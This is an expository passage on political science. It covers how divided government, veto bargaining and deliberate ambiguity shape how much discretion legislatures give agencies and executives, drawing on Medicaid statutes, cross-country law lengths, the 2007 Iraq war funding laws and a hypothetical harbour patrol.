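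Congress passed fewer of these laws after about 1970, as the parties moved apart, but it wrote more commands and more detail into them. Between 1969 and 2008 the estimated number of commands per Congress rose from 159 to 258, and the number of words specifying them rose faster. Farhang illustrates the word count with a 1949 law on overtime pay. The command to pay one and a half times an employee's "regular rate" took six lines. Congress used another 144 lines to define the regular rate and list exemptions, settling questions that an agency or a court would otherwise have had to decide.

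These trends are only suggestive, because many other things changed after 1970. Agencies had power to make rules, impose sanctions or decide cases for 88 percent of the commands, so the laws gave them more work as well as more detailed instructions.

Farhang and Miranda Yaver found stronger evidence when they studied how Congress divides the job of carrying out a law. They built an index of fragmentation from the number of officials and bodies with a role, the number of separate agencies, and the number of times that several of them had the same job. After controlling for other influences, they found that divided government was associated with more fragmentation. A president who wants to change how a fragmented law works has to get more people to comply. Farhang also cites David Lewis's finding that Congress is more likely to shield an agency from the president if it creates the agency under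 divided government, for example by fixing its leaders' terms or placing it outside the cabinet.

Congress can also bypass the executive by letting private citizens enforce a law in court. A president has much less influence over plaintiffs and judges than over an agency. Farhang reports that divided government strongly predicts greater use of private lawsuits. By 2003–2008, they were available for 30 percent of the regulatory commands that Congress enacted. For 87 percent of those commands, an agency could also make rules, decide cases or impose sanctions.

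Reliance on private lawsuits is linked in turn to more detailed statutes. Farhang (2018), in *Legislating for Litigation*, found that Congress wrote about twice as much detail into the parts of statutes that relied heavily on civil litigation and gave those parts more than twice as much attention in hearings. Farhang argues that legislators settle more questions in advance because they find courts harder to influence than agencies once a law has passed.

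Farhang's finding is relevant to the consent prediction because the association between reliance on lawsuits and more detailed text was especially strong on controversial subjects. Controversy therefore does not always produce vague laws. Some scholars had argued that it does, because legislators who face a controversial question prefer to leave the courts to take the blame for deciding it. But Farhang compared the parts of statutes that rely on litigation with the parts that do not, and compromise wording could still be common in both.

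The evidence linking divided government to detail is also indirect. Farhang shows that Congress is more likely to provide for private lawsuits under divided government, and that laws providing for them tend to be more detailed. But the laws in which party conflict led Congress to add private lawsuits may not be the ones with the most extra detail, so the two associations are weaker evidence than a direct test would be.

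All these studies also examine only laws that passed. If Congress writes tight limits and the president vetoes them, the executive keeps the powers it already had, and the data leave out the vetoed bill. Evidence from enacted laws may therefore overstate how far a distrustful Congress restricts the executive overall.

Some of the methods in Farhang's work would be of little use for armed forces. A lawsuit cannot stop a patrol that is about to fire, and splitting command of the patrol among several agencies could leave it unable to respond to an attack. Spending caps, expiry dates, reporting duties and bans on particular actions are easier to apply because Congress can write them into the mandate without dividing command.

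## Evidence from US states and parliaments

Epstein and O'Halloran's data include too few Congresses with split chambers to show whether these behave differently from Congresses in which the president's opponents control both chambers. The American states offer many more cases. In any year, some have unified government, some have a legislature controlled by the governor's opponents, and some have split chambers. The states also differ in features that are fixed for Congress, such as whether legislators work full-time and whether they can veto an agency's rules.

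Huber and colleagues used these differences to study state laws on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Divided government added the most detail where a well-paid legislature was united against the governor. They estimated that in most states a split legislature would write less detail than a legislature under unified government. This estimate fits the consent prediction better than the distrust prediction.

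### Four conditions for a detailed law

Huber and colleagues argue that a legislature has a reason to write detailed instructions when it disagrees with an agency, but that three other conditions determine whether it can and will do so.

One factor is a legislature's capacity to write detailed statutes. Many state legislators hold a second job, so time spent drafting costs them income. They also need to know which instructions will produce which results, and that takes experience, staff and specialized committees.

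Another factor is how hard it is for the actors whose consent is needed to agree on a text. Agreement is harder when the chambers disagree with each other as well as with the governor.

The last condition is the lack of an easier way to control the agency, such as a veto over its rules.

A legislature is most likely to write detailed limits when all the conditions hold at once. Suppose a state legislature distrusts the commander of the harbour patrol, but its members meet for two months a year and know little about ships. They want tight rules on firing but do not know what to write. With full-time committees they could draft forty clauses, but the governor's allies, if they held one chamber, would try to delete most of them. If the legislature could cancel the patrol's standing orders by a vote, it might write only that "the patrol shall issue rules on firing" and wait to read the rules.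 A legislature that trusted the commander would have no reason to write the forty clauses, however good its staff.

Huber and colleagues expect capacity to matter only when there is conflict, and more in a united legislature than in a split one. They also expect a legislative veto to replace detail mainly when the legislature is united, because the two chambers would agree on when to use it.

### The Medicaid test

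A fair test needs many legislatures that had to deal with the same subject at the same time. Medicaid in 1995 and 1996 came close to providing one. Medicaid payments had more than tripled since 1987, to $152.9 billion in 1996, and the Clinton administration had made it easier for states to get waivers from federal rules. The parties also disagreed about the program, with Democrats typically more concerned about access to care and Republicans about limiting costs and protecting providers.

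Huber and colleagues searched for every state law on medical care for Medicaid patients, removed appropriations and irrelevant passages, and counted more than 1.1 million new words. South Dakota added 216 words and California added 277,496; the average was 24,681. They left out Nebraska, which has only one chamber, and Virginia, which passed several nearly identical copies of its bills.

Two laws on managed care illustrate why a law's length was used to measure its detail. Alaska used just over 600 words to tell its health department to start at least two pilot projects, mostly in urban areas, and let the department decide which patients had to take part. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words on similar projects, specifying who should enroll and how, when the agency could refuse an applicant, and where clinics should be.

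The main regression covers 38 states outside the South. Southern Democrats were more conservative than other Democrats, so a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature there might not have disagreed much. Compared with unified government, the model predicts this many additional words:

United opposition legislature: −24,854 + 2.25P − 25,520V

Split legislature: −20,020 + 0.51P

P is legislators' yearly pay in dollars, which stands in for capacity. V is 1 if the legislature can veto agency rules and 0 if not. The model also adjusts for Medicaid spending per person and for California's unusually large output. At four levels of pay, the formulas give these differences, rounded to the nearest hundred words.

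| Legislators' yearly pay | United opposition, no veto over rules | United opposition, with veto over rules | Split legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | −2,400 | −27,900 | −14,900 |
| $20,000 | +20,100 | −5,400 | −9,800 |
| $30,000 | +42,600 | +17,100 | −4,700 |
| $40,000 | +65,100 | +39,600 | +400 |

When legislators are paid $30,000 and cannot veto agency rules, a legislature with both chambers controlled by the governor's opponents writes about 47,000 more words of law than one with chambers split between the parties. That difference is nearly twice the average state's total.

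The legislative pay level above which divided government lengthens laws also varies greatly. For a united opposition legislature without a veto over rules, it is $11,046, and 29 of the 48 states paid more than that. With a veto, it rises to about $22,400. For a split legislature, it is $39,254, which only six states exceeded.

### Why a split legislature might write less

Huber and colleagues expected statutes to be somewhat more detailed under both forms of divided government, because the chamber that opposes the governor has some bargaining power even in a split legislature. But most of their estimates for split legislatures are in the direction of less detail.

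A state's count of new words could fall because the chambers agreed on looser language or because they failed to agree and passed nothing. Only the first explanation fits the consent prediction, and a researcher cannot tell from the total which one is correct.

The difference between united and split legislatures is also less certain than it appears in the table. The effect of pay is 2.25 words per dollar in united legislatures and 0.51 in split ones, with standard errors of 0.91 and 0.39. If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 1.74 would be about 1.8 times its standard error, just under the usual threshold of 2. The estimates for split legislatures are also individually weak, and Huber and colleagues count them as significant only with one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass.

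Estimates at the bottom of the pay scale should be read with particular caution. The estimated fall of 27,900 words is more than the average state wrote in total, so the straight-line model cannot hold across the whole pay scale. A model designed for counts gave nearly identical results, which suggests that the main finding does not depend on assuming a straight line.

Adding the ten southern states lowers the pay thresholds to $10,635 for a united opposition legislature and $29,326 for a split one. Huber and colleagues found no support for the theory when they estimated the South separately. Either weaker party differences or the small number of states could explain this.

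A state's word count did not depend significantly on four other possible influences: how competitive its elections were, whether party control had just changed, how well it paid its health officials, and how much formal power its governor had. But the regression compares different states over a single two-year period and cannot follow one state as control changes, so states with united opposition legislatures may have differed from the others in some unmeasured way.

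*Legislation, Agency Policymaking, and Medicaid in Michigan* (2002) draws on interviews with legislators, health officials and interest groups about Medicaid, which took up a fifth of the state's budget. The interviews add some detail on how the process worked, but Huber and Shipan do not treat the case as a test of the theory, because Michigan's legislative capacity and its other means of control did not change during the period.

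### Does a longer law leave less discretion?

The harbour mandates are a simple check on using word counts to measure how tightly a mandate limits force. "The patrol may fire only at a vessel that has fired first" has 12 words. The vague mandate, which lets the patrol fire "only when necessary against a serious threat," has 11. The broadest, which lets the patrol fire at any vessel that enters the harbour at night, has 13. If longer mandates were counted as tighter, the broadest would rank as the tightest.

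Real statutes are much longer, and over thousands of words length probably tracks detail more closely. Huber and colleagues read dozens of the Medicaid laws and concluded that the longer ones constrained agencies more. The laws also all covered one subject, in one language and mostly within one legal tradition.

In their book, Huber and Shipan also distinguish statutory language about policy from language about procedure. They argue that an official can write a required report or consult a required group and still choose almost any policy, whereas a statute that orders one policy rules out the others. Most of the fourteen constraints in Epstein and O'Halloran's index are procedural, so the two research programs measure different kinds of limit. An opposition legislature might increase one kind without increasing the other.

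Comparing countries is harder still. In *Law and the Construction of Policy*, Page examines the laws that five countries passed in 2014 and rejects length as a measure of discretion. The word counts in the table exclude budgets, treaties and similar special cases. Total words are the number of laws multiplied by their average length.

| Country | Laws | Average words per law | Words in total | Laws with language that delegates power to make regulations |
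|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 23 | 26,002 | 598,000 | 83% |
| France | 50 | 13,420 | 671,000 | 80% |
| United States | 103 | 6,129 | 631,000 | No comparable count |
| Germany | 48 | 3,858 | 185,000 | 35% |
| Sweden | 678 | 625 | 424,000 | About 15% |

The average British law was 42 times as long as the average Swedish one, but Britain's laws for the year were only 1.4 times as long in total as Sweden's. Much of the difference in average length comes from how each country divides its legislation into separate laws.

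The four European countries also rank in the same order by the length of their laws and by how likely those laws are to delegate power. We would not expect this if long laws left little discretion. The pattern is partly mechanical, since a longer text has more room for a delegating clause, but it is still a serious problem for treating a British law as tighter than a Swedish one because it has more words.

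Legal tradition explains some of the brevity. Swedish courts interpret a statute with the help of the reports and debates that preceded it, so the text itself can be very short. The Swedish constitution, like the French, also lets the government make some regulations without authorization from parliament. A short statute there may therefore be weak evidence of how much parliament trusts the government.

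Page found that detailed conditions on delegated powers are common in American laws and uncommon in European ones. For example, a 2014 water act let the Secretary of the Army extend a study by up to three years if it was too complex to finish on time. For each extension, the secretary had to notify two congressional committees and identify the reasons from a list in the act. This pattern fits a system in which Congress delegates to an executive it does not control, but the comparison is between systems with different constitutions, so it does not isolate the effect of divided government.

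### Labour laws in parliamentary democracies

In a parliamentary system, the cabinet usually dominates the drafting of laws and runs the ministries that apply them, so the executive is, as Page puts it, "largely delegating to itself." Distrust then arises inside the government or between the government and the parties whose votes it needs. For example, a coalition partner may want to restrict a minister from another party.

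Huber and colleagues expected more conflict under a minority government than under a single-party majority, and expected unstable cabinets to be less able to write detailed laws. If so, a minority government should write longer laws, provided its ministers stay in office long enough to draft them. The same reasoning applies to coalitions whose members distrust one another. The 2001 article suggested this idea for further research and did not test it on any parliament.

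In *The Design of Laws Across Parliamentary Systems* (2002), Huber and Shipan tested the theory on labour laws in 19 parliamentary democracies. They could not reuse the Medicaid design, because no single issue had forced all 19 countries to legislate at the same time. They therefore needed another way to ensure that differences between the laws did not simply reflect differences in subject.

If coalition or minority governments write longer laws than single-party majorities, that counts against the broad claim that parties who need each other's consent write vague laws. It does not refute the narrower claim that they leave disputed clauses vague. A long labour law could still leave "reasonable notice" undefined because the coalition partners disagreed about it.

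Because some countries nearly always have coalition governments, the effect of their drafting traditions could also be mistaken for an effect of coalitions. In *Laws, Institutions, and Policymaking Processes* (2002), Huber and Shipan contrast a precise Irish law on sexual harassment with a much more ambiguous German one. Distrust might explain the difference, but so might the courts, because judges in common-law countries such as Ireland tend to keep closer to the text of a statute, which gives drafters a reason to write in more detail. The best evidence would come from comparing one country's laws before and after a change from single-party to coalition government, with the disputed clauses examined separately.

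### Welfare laws from 1935 to 1996

Volden's *Delegating Power to Bureaucracies* (2002) examines when state legislatures gave agencies advisory or policy-making powers over Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash welfare program for poor families. It covers 1935 to 1996, a period long enough to follow the same state under different governments. Contrary to the simple distrust prediction, the study found no general link between delegation and unified government.

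Legislators relied on agencies to resolve uncertainty, especially when they had little information of their own. This is consistent with the harbour model, in which a legislature that knows less leaves more discretion, and with Huber and colleagues' argument about capacity.

Party did affect who controlled the agency. In a related article from the same year, Volden found that legislators gave governors more power to appoint members of welfare boards when the governor was from their own party. An opposition legislature may therefore be willing to create a powerful board as long as the governor does not choose its members. Congress did something similar with the commission on military bases.

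### A century of state statutes

*Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts* (Vannoni, Ash and Morelli, 2020) replaces hand coding with software that analyzes the grammar of each sentence in the laws of all 50 states. The software identifies the subject and main verb and sorts legal statements into delegations, constraints, permissions and entitlements.

Their measure of detail is the number of such statements in a state's laws over two years. They studied how it changed between 1900 and 2000 when states introduced merit systems, which protect officials from dismissal for political reasons. Detail rose by 0.137 log points (standard error 0.0625), or about 15 percent. Legislators who could no longer rely on the threat of dismissal apparently wrote more into the statutes. This supports Huber and colleagues' fourth condition with evidence from legislators who lost a means of control,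 whereas some in the Medicaid study had an additional one.

Divided government had no clear effect on statutory detail. The estimate was −0.026 with a standard error of 0.029, compatible with anything from about 8 percent less detail to 3 percent more. This need not contradict the Medicaid results, because the measure combines united and split legislatures and covers all subjects, including many on which the parties hardly disagreed. If a united opposition writes more detail and a split legislature writes less, the average of the two could easily be close to zero.

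A second analysis, for 1935 to 2010, measured delegation to the governor. Let D be the number of statements that delegate to the governor, C the number that constrain the governor, and M the number of all statements in the session's laws. The measure is

Delegation = D/M − (C/M) × (D/M)

This measure is a version of Epstein and O'Halloran's index. It was about 0.005 higher under unified government, equivalent to roughly five more delegating statements per thousand. With a standard error of 0.0027, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Without the adjustment for constraints, the difference was 0.0068 (standard error 0.0031), which meets that threshold.

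The direction of the result fits the distrust prediction, but the software defines delegation oddly. It counts an order such as "the governor shall act" as a delegation, but treats "the governor may act" as a permission, which the formula does not count as a delegation. For the harbour patrol, it would count "the patrol shall guard the harbour" as a delegation, but would class both the broadest grant ("may fire at any vessel") and the tightest limit ("may fire only at a vessel that has fired first") as permissions.

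The method is weakest at measuring constraints. Vannoni and colleagues compared the software's counts with hand coding of more than 150 European Community laws. The counts explained 44 percent of the variation in hand-coded delegations but only 6 percent of the variation in hand-coded constraints.

Fabio Franchino produced those hand-coded data for a study of how the member states' governments, meeting in the Council of Ministers, delegated to the European Commission. According to Vannoni and colleagues, he found that the Council delegated more when the governments' preferences were closer together. This is only weak evidence against the consent prediction, because a count of delegations does not measure how vague each one is.

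### Agency rules and must-pass laws

Agencies may also become more active under divided government, however statutes are worded. Boushey and McGrath (2016) analyzed more than 150,000 rules that state agencies proposed or adopted from 1994 to 2010, and found that divided government increased the volume, content and breadth of rulemaking. They argue that agencies exploit disagreement among the politicians who could overrule them, as the agency did in the numerical example where three veto players wanted different policies.

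An agency that writes more rules does not necessarily have more discretion, since a detailed statute may require twenty rules where a short one would have required two. But if Boushey and McGrath are right about the cause, a legislature can set tighter limits in its new statutes and still lose power to agencies, because agencies make fuller use of the powers they have under old statutes.

The most direct recent evidence on wording comes from Congress. *Divided We Legislate* (Cowburn, Hurka and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rate the precision of individual sentences in all 44,346 public laws from 1873 to 2025. This avoids the main weakness of a word count, since a long sentence can still be rated as vague. The paper compares precision with party conflict in congressional speeches. Such conflict is related to divided government but can also be high when one party controls both Congress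 and the presidency.

More conflict was associated with more precise laws, and the association has strengthened in the modern era. But in must-pass laws and in contested parts of omnibus laws, which combine many subjects in one bill, more conflict was associated with provisions that were vaguer and narrower in scope. Legislators who cannot get the limits they want can let an optional bill fail, but the failure of a must-pass law hurts everyone, so they have more reason to accept wording they would otherwise reject.

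## How the need for a signature widens discretion

Congress usually needs the president's signature on a law that restricts the president's own agencies. This moves policy toward what the president wants. Whether it also widens the agencies' discretion depends largely on how well Congress can predict what the president will accept.

### When Congress knows what the president will accept

Suppose the harbour patrol can't spend any money until Congress passes a law. Congress wants to give it $100 million. The president wants $30 million, but would accept anything up to $60 million rather than have no patrol. If Congress knows this, it passes a bill for exactly $60 million and the president signs it. The patrol gets $40 million less than Congress wanted because the president could have vetoed the bill, but the president has no discretion.

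*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews models of this kind. When everyone's preferences are known, Congress never sends a bill that the president will successfully veto, so a lack of vetoes doesn't show that the veto is weak. The president also gains nothing by holding out for a better offer, because Congress would make the same offer again.

The possibility of an override limits how much Congress has to concede to the president. If the legislator whose vote would complete the two-thirds majority wants $40 million, that legislator prefers $80 million to nothing, so Congress can pass $80 million over a veto.

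### When Congress has to guess

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies bargaining between a proposer, here Congress, and a veto player, here the president. The status quo is 0, Congress wants 1, and the president wants v, which only the president knows. In the harbour example, 1 stands for $100 million.

Congress can offer a range [c, 1] and let the president spend any amount within it. A president who wants to spend less than c/2 would rather spend nothing than c, and so vetoes the bill. One who wants to spend between c/2 and c signs it and spends c. One who wants to spend more than c signs it and spends the preferred amount, v.

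Let v lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let Congress's loss be the square of the shortfall from 1. Its expected loss is

L(c) = c/2 + (c/2)(1 − c)² + (1 − c)³/3 = 1/3 + c³/6

The three terms before the second equals sign cover presidents who veto the bill, those who spend the minimum, and those who spend more. Any minimum above zero makes Congress worse off, so its best bill lets the president spend any amount up to $100 million.

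If Congress instead offers a single amount a, its expected loss is a/2 + (1 − a/2)(1 − a)², which is lowest at a = 2/3.

| What the bill allows | Chance of a veto | Congress's expected loss | President's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly $100 million | 50% | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| Exactly $67 million | 33% | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Any amount from $67 million to $100 million | 33% | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| Any amount up to $100 million | 0% | 0.33 | 0 |

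Congress writes the bill and makes the only offer, yet the president gets exactly the amount the president wanted. If Congress had known v, its expected loss would have halved, to 0.17. A president who wants $30 million therefore has a good reason not to say so.

In the distrust model, the legislature gave the commander discretion because it needed what the commander knew about the night's fog and traffic. Here the president knows nothing useful about the harbour, and Congress would like to spend $100 million in every case, so its only reason to give the president a choice is to avoid a veto.

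### Less agreement, more discretion

Now suppose Congress learns that the president is probably closer to its own view. Let the probability of each v be proportional to v, so that the president is twice as likely to want $80 million as $40 million. The average president now wants $67 million rather than $50 million. Congress has less reason to fear a veto, so it does best with a minimum of $50 million, which leaves the president a range half as wide as before.

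Kartik and colleagues prove more generally that, among bills that offer a range, more expected agreement brings less discretion, which reverses the ally principle. Their proof uses a strict definition of more agreement, under which higher values of v become more likely relative to lower ones across the whole scale. Looser definitions allow exceptions. The benefit to Congress can also be small. In the example, the $50 million minimum reduces its expected loss only from 0.167 to 0.161.

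The case for discretion also depends more on Congress's attitude to risk than the harbour cap did. If every v is equally likely and losses grow in proportion to the shortfall, every minimum from zero to $100 million gives Congress the same expected loss, 0.50. Congress prefers a wide range only if it minds large shortfalls more than proportionately or thinks the president probably wants little, and it gives more discretion the more it fears a large shortfall.

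There must also be some outcome that both sides prefer to the status quo. A president who wants no patrol will veto any amount, so total disagreement produces no new spending and no useful discretion. If Congress knows that the president wants at least $20 million, it should never allow less than $40 million, because any such president would accept that amount.

Kartik and colleagues point out a difficulty in testing the model. The president might tell congressional leaders privately that $30 million is acceptable, and Congress might then pass a bill for exactly that amount. The outcome would be the same as under the widest range, but the statute would appear to leave the president no choice. A researcher who measured discretion from the text would miss the president's influence.

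### The Iraq funding laws of 2007

Kartik and colleagues' example from American politics is the funding of the Iraq war in 2007. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, and President George W. Bush was a Republican. In January Bush announced a plan to send 28,500 more troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Iraqi Freedom and Detainee Issues*. Democrats used the war funding bill to oppose him.

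That bill, H.R. 1591, required troops to start leaving by October 1, or sooner if the Iraqi government missed certain benchmarks. Kartik and colleagues say the deadline for withdrawal was April 2008, but Fox News (2015) calls April 1, 2008 a nonbinding goal for completing it. The bill allowed some troops to stay to train Iraqi forces or attack terrorist networks.

The final text of H.R. 1591 also barred spending to deploy any unit to Iraq unless the head of its military department certified, 15 days ahead, that the unit was "fully mission capable." Even this bill gave the president some discretion. The version that the House passed in March, reproduced in Be About Peace's *HR 1591 Iraq Accountability Act Passed 3-23-07* (2007), limited how soon units could return to Iraq but let the president waive the limit for one unit at a time on national security grounds.

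The House passed the final bill by 218 votes to 208, which was 66 votes short of two-thirds. Bush vetoed it on May 1. On May 24 Congress passed a replacement, the *U.S. Troop Readiness, Veterans' Care, Katrina Recovery, and Iraq Accountability Appropriations Act*, and Bush signed it the next day.

The replacement had no withdrawal date. Its section 1314 required that American strategy "be conditioned on the Iraqi government meeting benchmarks" and listed eighteen of them (*United States Statutes at Large*). Some were easy to check, such as providing three trained brigades for Baghdad, but others were as loose as "even handed enforcement of the law" or an unspecified reduction in sectarian violence. The administration had already agreed on benchmarks with the Iraqi government in August 2006 (Congressional Research Service 2008), so Democrats had not forced the idea on it.

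Kartik and colleagues say these "vague metrics" gave Bush more discretion, but the lack of consequences probably mattered more than the loose wording. The benchmarks were goals for the Iraqi government, and Bush judged whether its progress was satisfactory. If it was not, he had to report how he would revise his strategy, but he did not have to withdraw troops. The act required a withdrawal only if the Iraqi government formally asked for one.

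Economic aid to Iraq was the only money that depended on the benchmarks, and Bush could waive that condition by sending Congress a written justification. He signed *Waiver of Limitation on Obligation and Expenditure of $642.5 Million* (2007) on July 12, three days before his first progress report was due, and a second waiver, for $1,051.6 million, on September 28.

Distrust still affected other parts of the act. Congress banned spending on permanent bases in Iraq or on American control of Iraqi oil. It withheld 15 percent of the act's operating money for the Defense Department until the department reported on its contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. It ordered the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to judge separately whether Iraq had met each benchmark. Bush accepted these detailed limits and the outside scrutiny, but he would not accept a date for withdrawal.

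### Did Congress simply lose?

One might object that Congress did not choose to give Bush discretion in any meaningful sense. It wanted a withdrawal, lacked the votes to override him, and gave up. Its later behaviour supports this, since the House majority had evidently not come to trust Bush's judgment. In July the House passed the *Responsible Redeployment from Iraq Act* (2007), which required a reduction to a limited presence by April 1, 2008. A later funding bill would have started withdrawals within 30 days, with a goal of finishing by December 15, 2008, according to the Congressional Record.

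The objection is largely right about the mechanism. In Kartik and colleagues' model, Congress gives ground because it doesn't know what the president will accept, and Bush's view of a withdrawal date was well known. But in Cameron and McCarty's basic model, a Congress that knew his position would have sent him an acceptable bill the first time. Democrats may have hoped he would back down, or wanted voters to see him refuse.

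Bush's bargaining power is also puzzling, because without a new law the money for the war would eventually have run out, which should have worried him more than his opponents. A defence appropriation from September 2006 kept the war going after the veto, according to Academic.ru's entry on the act, so there was no immediate crisis. Yet the House approved new war funding by 280 votes to 142. Most members were apparently unwilling to let the money run out, so Bush had no reason to accept a withdrawal date.

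For predicting what a mandate will contain, though, it doesn't matter whether the legislature conceded a limit or was defeated on it. A united opposition legislature distrusted the president, wrote a limit on how he could use the armed forces, and had to remove it to get his signature. The case is good evidence that the veto can keep a distrustful legislature from limiting the president, but weak evidence that uncertainty about his position caused the limit's removal.

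### Powers the executive already holds

The president in the spending example can't do anything without a law, but often the executive already has a power and Congress wants to take some of it back.

In the harbour example, suppose an earlier legislature trusted the president and let the commander close a zone of up to 0.9 kilometres. A new president then appoints a commander with a bias of 0.3, and the legislature wants to lower the cap to 0.7. If the president wants the same zones as the commander, the lower cap would raise the president's expected loss from 0.021 to 0.072, so the president vetoes the change and the cap stays at 0.9.

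Now suppose the existing law fixes the zone at 0.5 every night. The president's expected loss is 0.173, and the same cap of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.072. This president signs the bill that the other president vetoed, and the legislature gains too.

Craig Volden built a formal theory around this dependence on existing law in *A Formal Model of the Politics of Delegation in a Separation of Powers System* (2002). According to a summary on Wikisum, a collection of graduate students' notes, he argues that executives fight to keep powers they received under unified government after control becomes divided, especially if they agree with the agency that holds them. Volden shows that adding a veto can change Epstein and O'Halloran's prediction that discretion falls as the two branches move apart, although they had asserted that it would not.

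Volden also finds conditions under which discretion increases as the branches' preferences diverge. Kartik and colleagues note that this result, unlike theirs, still depends on the agency's expertise. In Volden's model, the legislature therefore has a reason to delegate even apart from the veto.

### Gridlock when conditions change

Callander and Krehbiel (2012) argue in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* that opponents who can't agree on any change to a law may still agree to let someone else adjust it. This reason to delegate applies even if the agency has no special expertise and the president isn't secretive.

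In their example, a bill needs the votes of a left legislator who wants an outcome of 0 and a right legislator who wants 2. The current law produces an outcome of 1.5. Any change would make one of them worse off, so neither can get a bill passed. But conditions will change before the second of two periods, moving the outcome up or down by 0.5 with equal probability.

If the law stays as it is, the expected loss over both periods, again using squared distances, is 4.75 for the left legislator and 0.75 for the right legislator. An agency that wanted an outcome of 1.5 and could adjust policy freely would keep the outcome there in both periods, reducing the losses to 4.50 and 0.50. Both legislators gain because both dislike swings in the outcome. They would both accept an unrestricted agency with any ideal outcome between 1.39 and 1.54.

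The legislators can't make the adjustment themselves. If conditions push the outcome up to 2, the right legislator has exactly what she wants and blocks a correction, and the left legislator does the same if it falls to 1. These vetoes also protect the agency, since neither legislator can later take back its power without the other's consent.

Limits make a wider range of agencies acceptable, with ideal outcomes anywhere between 1 and 2, but they also prevent the agency from smoothing out every swing in outcomes. The median legislator proposes some limit on nearly every agency. But a median legislator who wants an outcome below 1 does best with an unrestricted agency whose ideal outcome is 1.39. A limited agency closer to the median's view would be worse, because the right legislator would demand more in return for accepting the swings.

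More disagreement does not always produce more delegation in this model. If the right legislator wanted 3 instead of 2, the two would accept an unrestricted agency only between 1.46 and 1.54.

Callander and Krehbiel leave the president out of the model but suggest treating the president as one of the two legislators who can block a bill. If the president replaces the right legislator and the agency shares the president's goals, the left legislator refuses to delegate to the agency, with or without limits. This holds in all the moderate settings they analyse, where the president's ideal outcome is at least one shock away from the existing law and only agencies less than one shock away receive any power. The theory therefore suits a body that stands between the parties, like the base-closing commission, much better than a force that takes orders from the president.

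### When the veto outweighs distrust

The veto protects discretion most when the president is content with no new law. A president who already holds a power can veto a limit on it and keep using it, but one who needs a new power, or the renewal of an old one, has to consider the limits Congress attaches. Expiry dates therefore weaken the veto's protection. If the harbour commander's power to close zones lapses after two years, a president who vetoes the cap of 0.7 may be left with no zone.

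The Autonomous Warfare Command falls between these cases. The defense secretary can give it some existing powers without a new law, so Congress can bargain only with the additional powers and money its leaders want.

Uncertainty about the president's position widens discretion when Congress believes the president would sign some bill but does not know which. If the president has stated a credible minimum, Congress can write an exact rule that just meets it. If the president opposes any change, wider discretion won't secure a signature unless it includes the option of changing nothing. Callander and Krehbiel's effect depends instead on uncertainty about future conditions and on finding an agent both sides can tolerate.

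When a bill must pass, the side that fears failure more concedes more. Congress can let an optional limit fail and try again after the next election. Attaching the limit to a funding bill gives the president more to lose from a veto, but it also puts at risk money that members of Congress want to spend. In 2007 Bush vetoed an Iraq war funding bill because it set a withdrawal date, and Congress then provided the funding without one.

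## How parties agree on words and leave the meaning open

Negotiators can drop a disputed limit, as Democrats did with the Iraq withdrawal date in 2007, or they can sometimes keep a clause on the subject and word it so that each side can read it differently. The mandate then contains a limit, but nobody knows how strict it is until someone has to interpret it.

### From a dispute to a phrase

Suppose one party in the harbour legislature wants the patrol to fire only at vessels that have fired first, while the other wants it to be free to fire at any boat that ignores a warning. Neither has the votes to impose its rule, and the patrol's funding is about to run out, so they agree that the patrol may fire "only when necessary against a serious threat." One party tells its voters that it has restrained the patrol, and the other says that the patrol can now defend the harbour. Months later, an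 unlit boat approaches at speed, and an admiral or a judge has to decide which party's reading of the phrase is correct.

The deadline matters because with more time the parties might have found a clear rule that both could accept. Both readings of the phrase must also be plausible, or one party would have nothing to announce.

Robinson (2013), in *Deferring to Congressional Interpretations of Ambiguous Statutory Provisions*, calls such ambiguity "the price of passage" and describes two forms. Sometimes the negotiators have a quiet understanding of how agencies and courts will read the words. At other times they play a "policy lottery," in which each side takes its chances with whoever interprets the law later.

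Much vague wording does not come from a compromise. The Freedom of Information Act protects some law enforcement records if their release would invade "personal privacy," and in 2011 the Supreme Court rejected AT&T's argument that a corporation has personal privacy too. Legislators had probably never thought about the question. If legislators were already giving a phrase different meanings when they voted for it, that is better evidence of a deliberate compromise than vagueness alone.

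### What each side has to believe

A party that accepts the phrase is making a bet. Let g be what it gains, compared with having no law, if its own reading prevails, and let l be what it loses if the other side's reading prevails. If the party thinks its own reading will prevail with probability p, it should accept when

pg − (1 − p)l > 0, or p > l/(g + l)

In the table, the two parties have the same stakes.

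| Gain if own reading prevails | Loss if rival reading prevails | Credit with voters at once | Lowest p at which a party accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 38% |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 63% |
| 6 | 10 | 3 | 44% |

With the stakes in the first row, the parties can agree even if both think the chances are even, because each then expects to gain 2. A clear text would have failed because either reading would have left one party 6 worse off. With the stakes in the second row, each party will agree only if it thinks it has at least a 63 percent chance of winning. They cannot both be right, so the deal depends on at least one of them being too optimistic.

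Credit with voters can make the deal worthwhile even when neither party is optimistic about how the law will be interpreted. In the third row, each party gains 3 as soon as the law passes, because it can claim a victory whatever an interpreter decides later. Robinson adds that legislators can also reduce their loss by blaming an agency or a court if the eventual reading is unpopular.

Credit also helps explain why the parties do not write a rule halfway between their positions. With the stakes in the first row, a clear rule worth 2 to each party would match the bet's average payoff, and a cautious party would prefer the rule. But a halfway rule is harder to present as a victory, and someone has to work it out before Friday.

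The bet depends mostly on who will interpret the phrase. If the president's own commander will decide what "serious threat" means, the opposition might put its chances of winning at 10 percent. It would then expect to lose 4.4 even with the favourable stakes in the first row, so it should refuse. The phrase works best as a compromise when neither side can predict the interpreter's decision, or when both expect to win.

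### Keeping both claims alive

*Statutes with Multiple Personality Disorders* (Grundfest and Pritchard 2002) describes a contest between legislators who want a statute to mean two things and courts that are supposed to work out what it means. If judges could reliably draw the same meaning from a vague text, each party would know in advance which side would win, and the text would be useless as a compromise. Legislators therefore have a reason to develop what Grundfest and Pritchard call a "technology of ambiguity," which includes putting conflicting explanations on the record. As long as courts disagree, both sides can keep saying they won. Judges may not try very hard to resolve the ambiguity, since vague statutes give them more discretion too.

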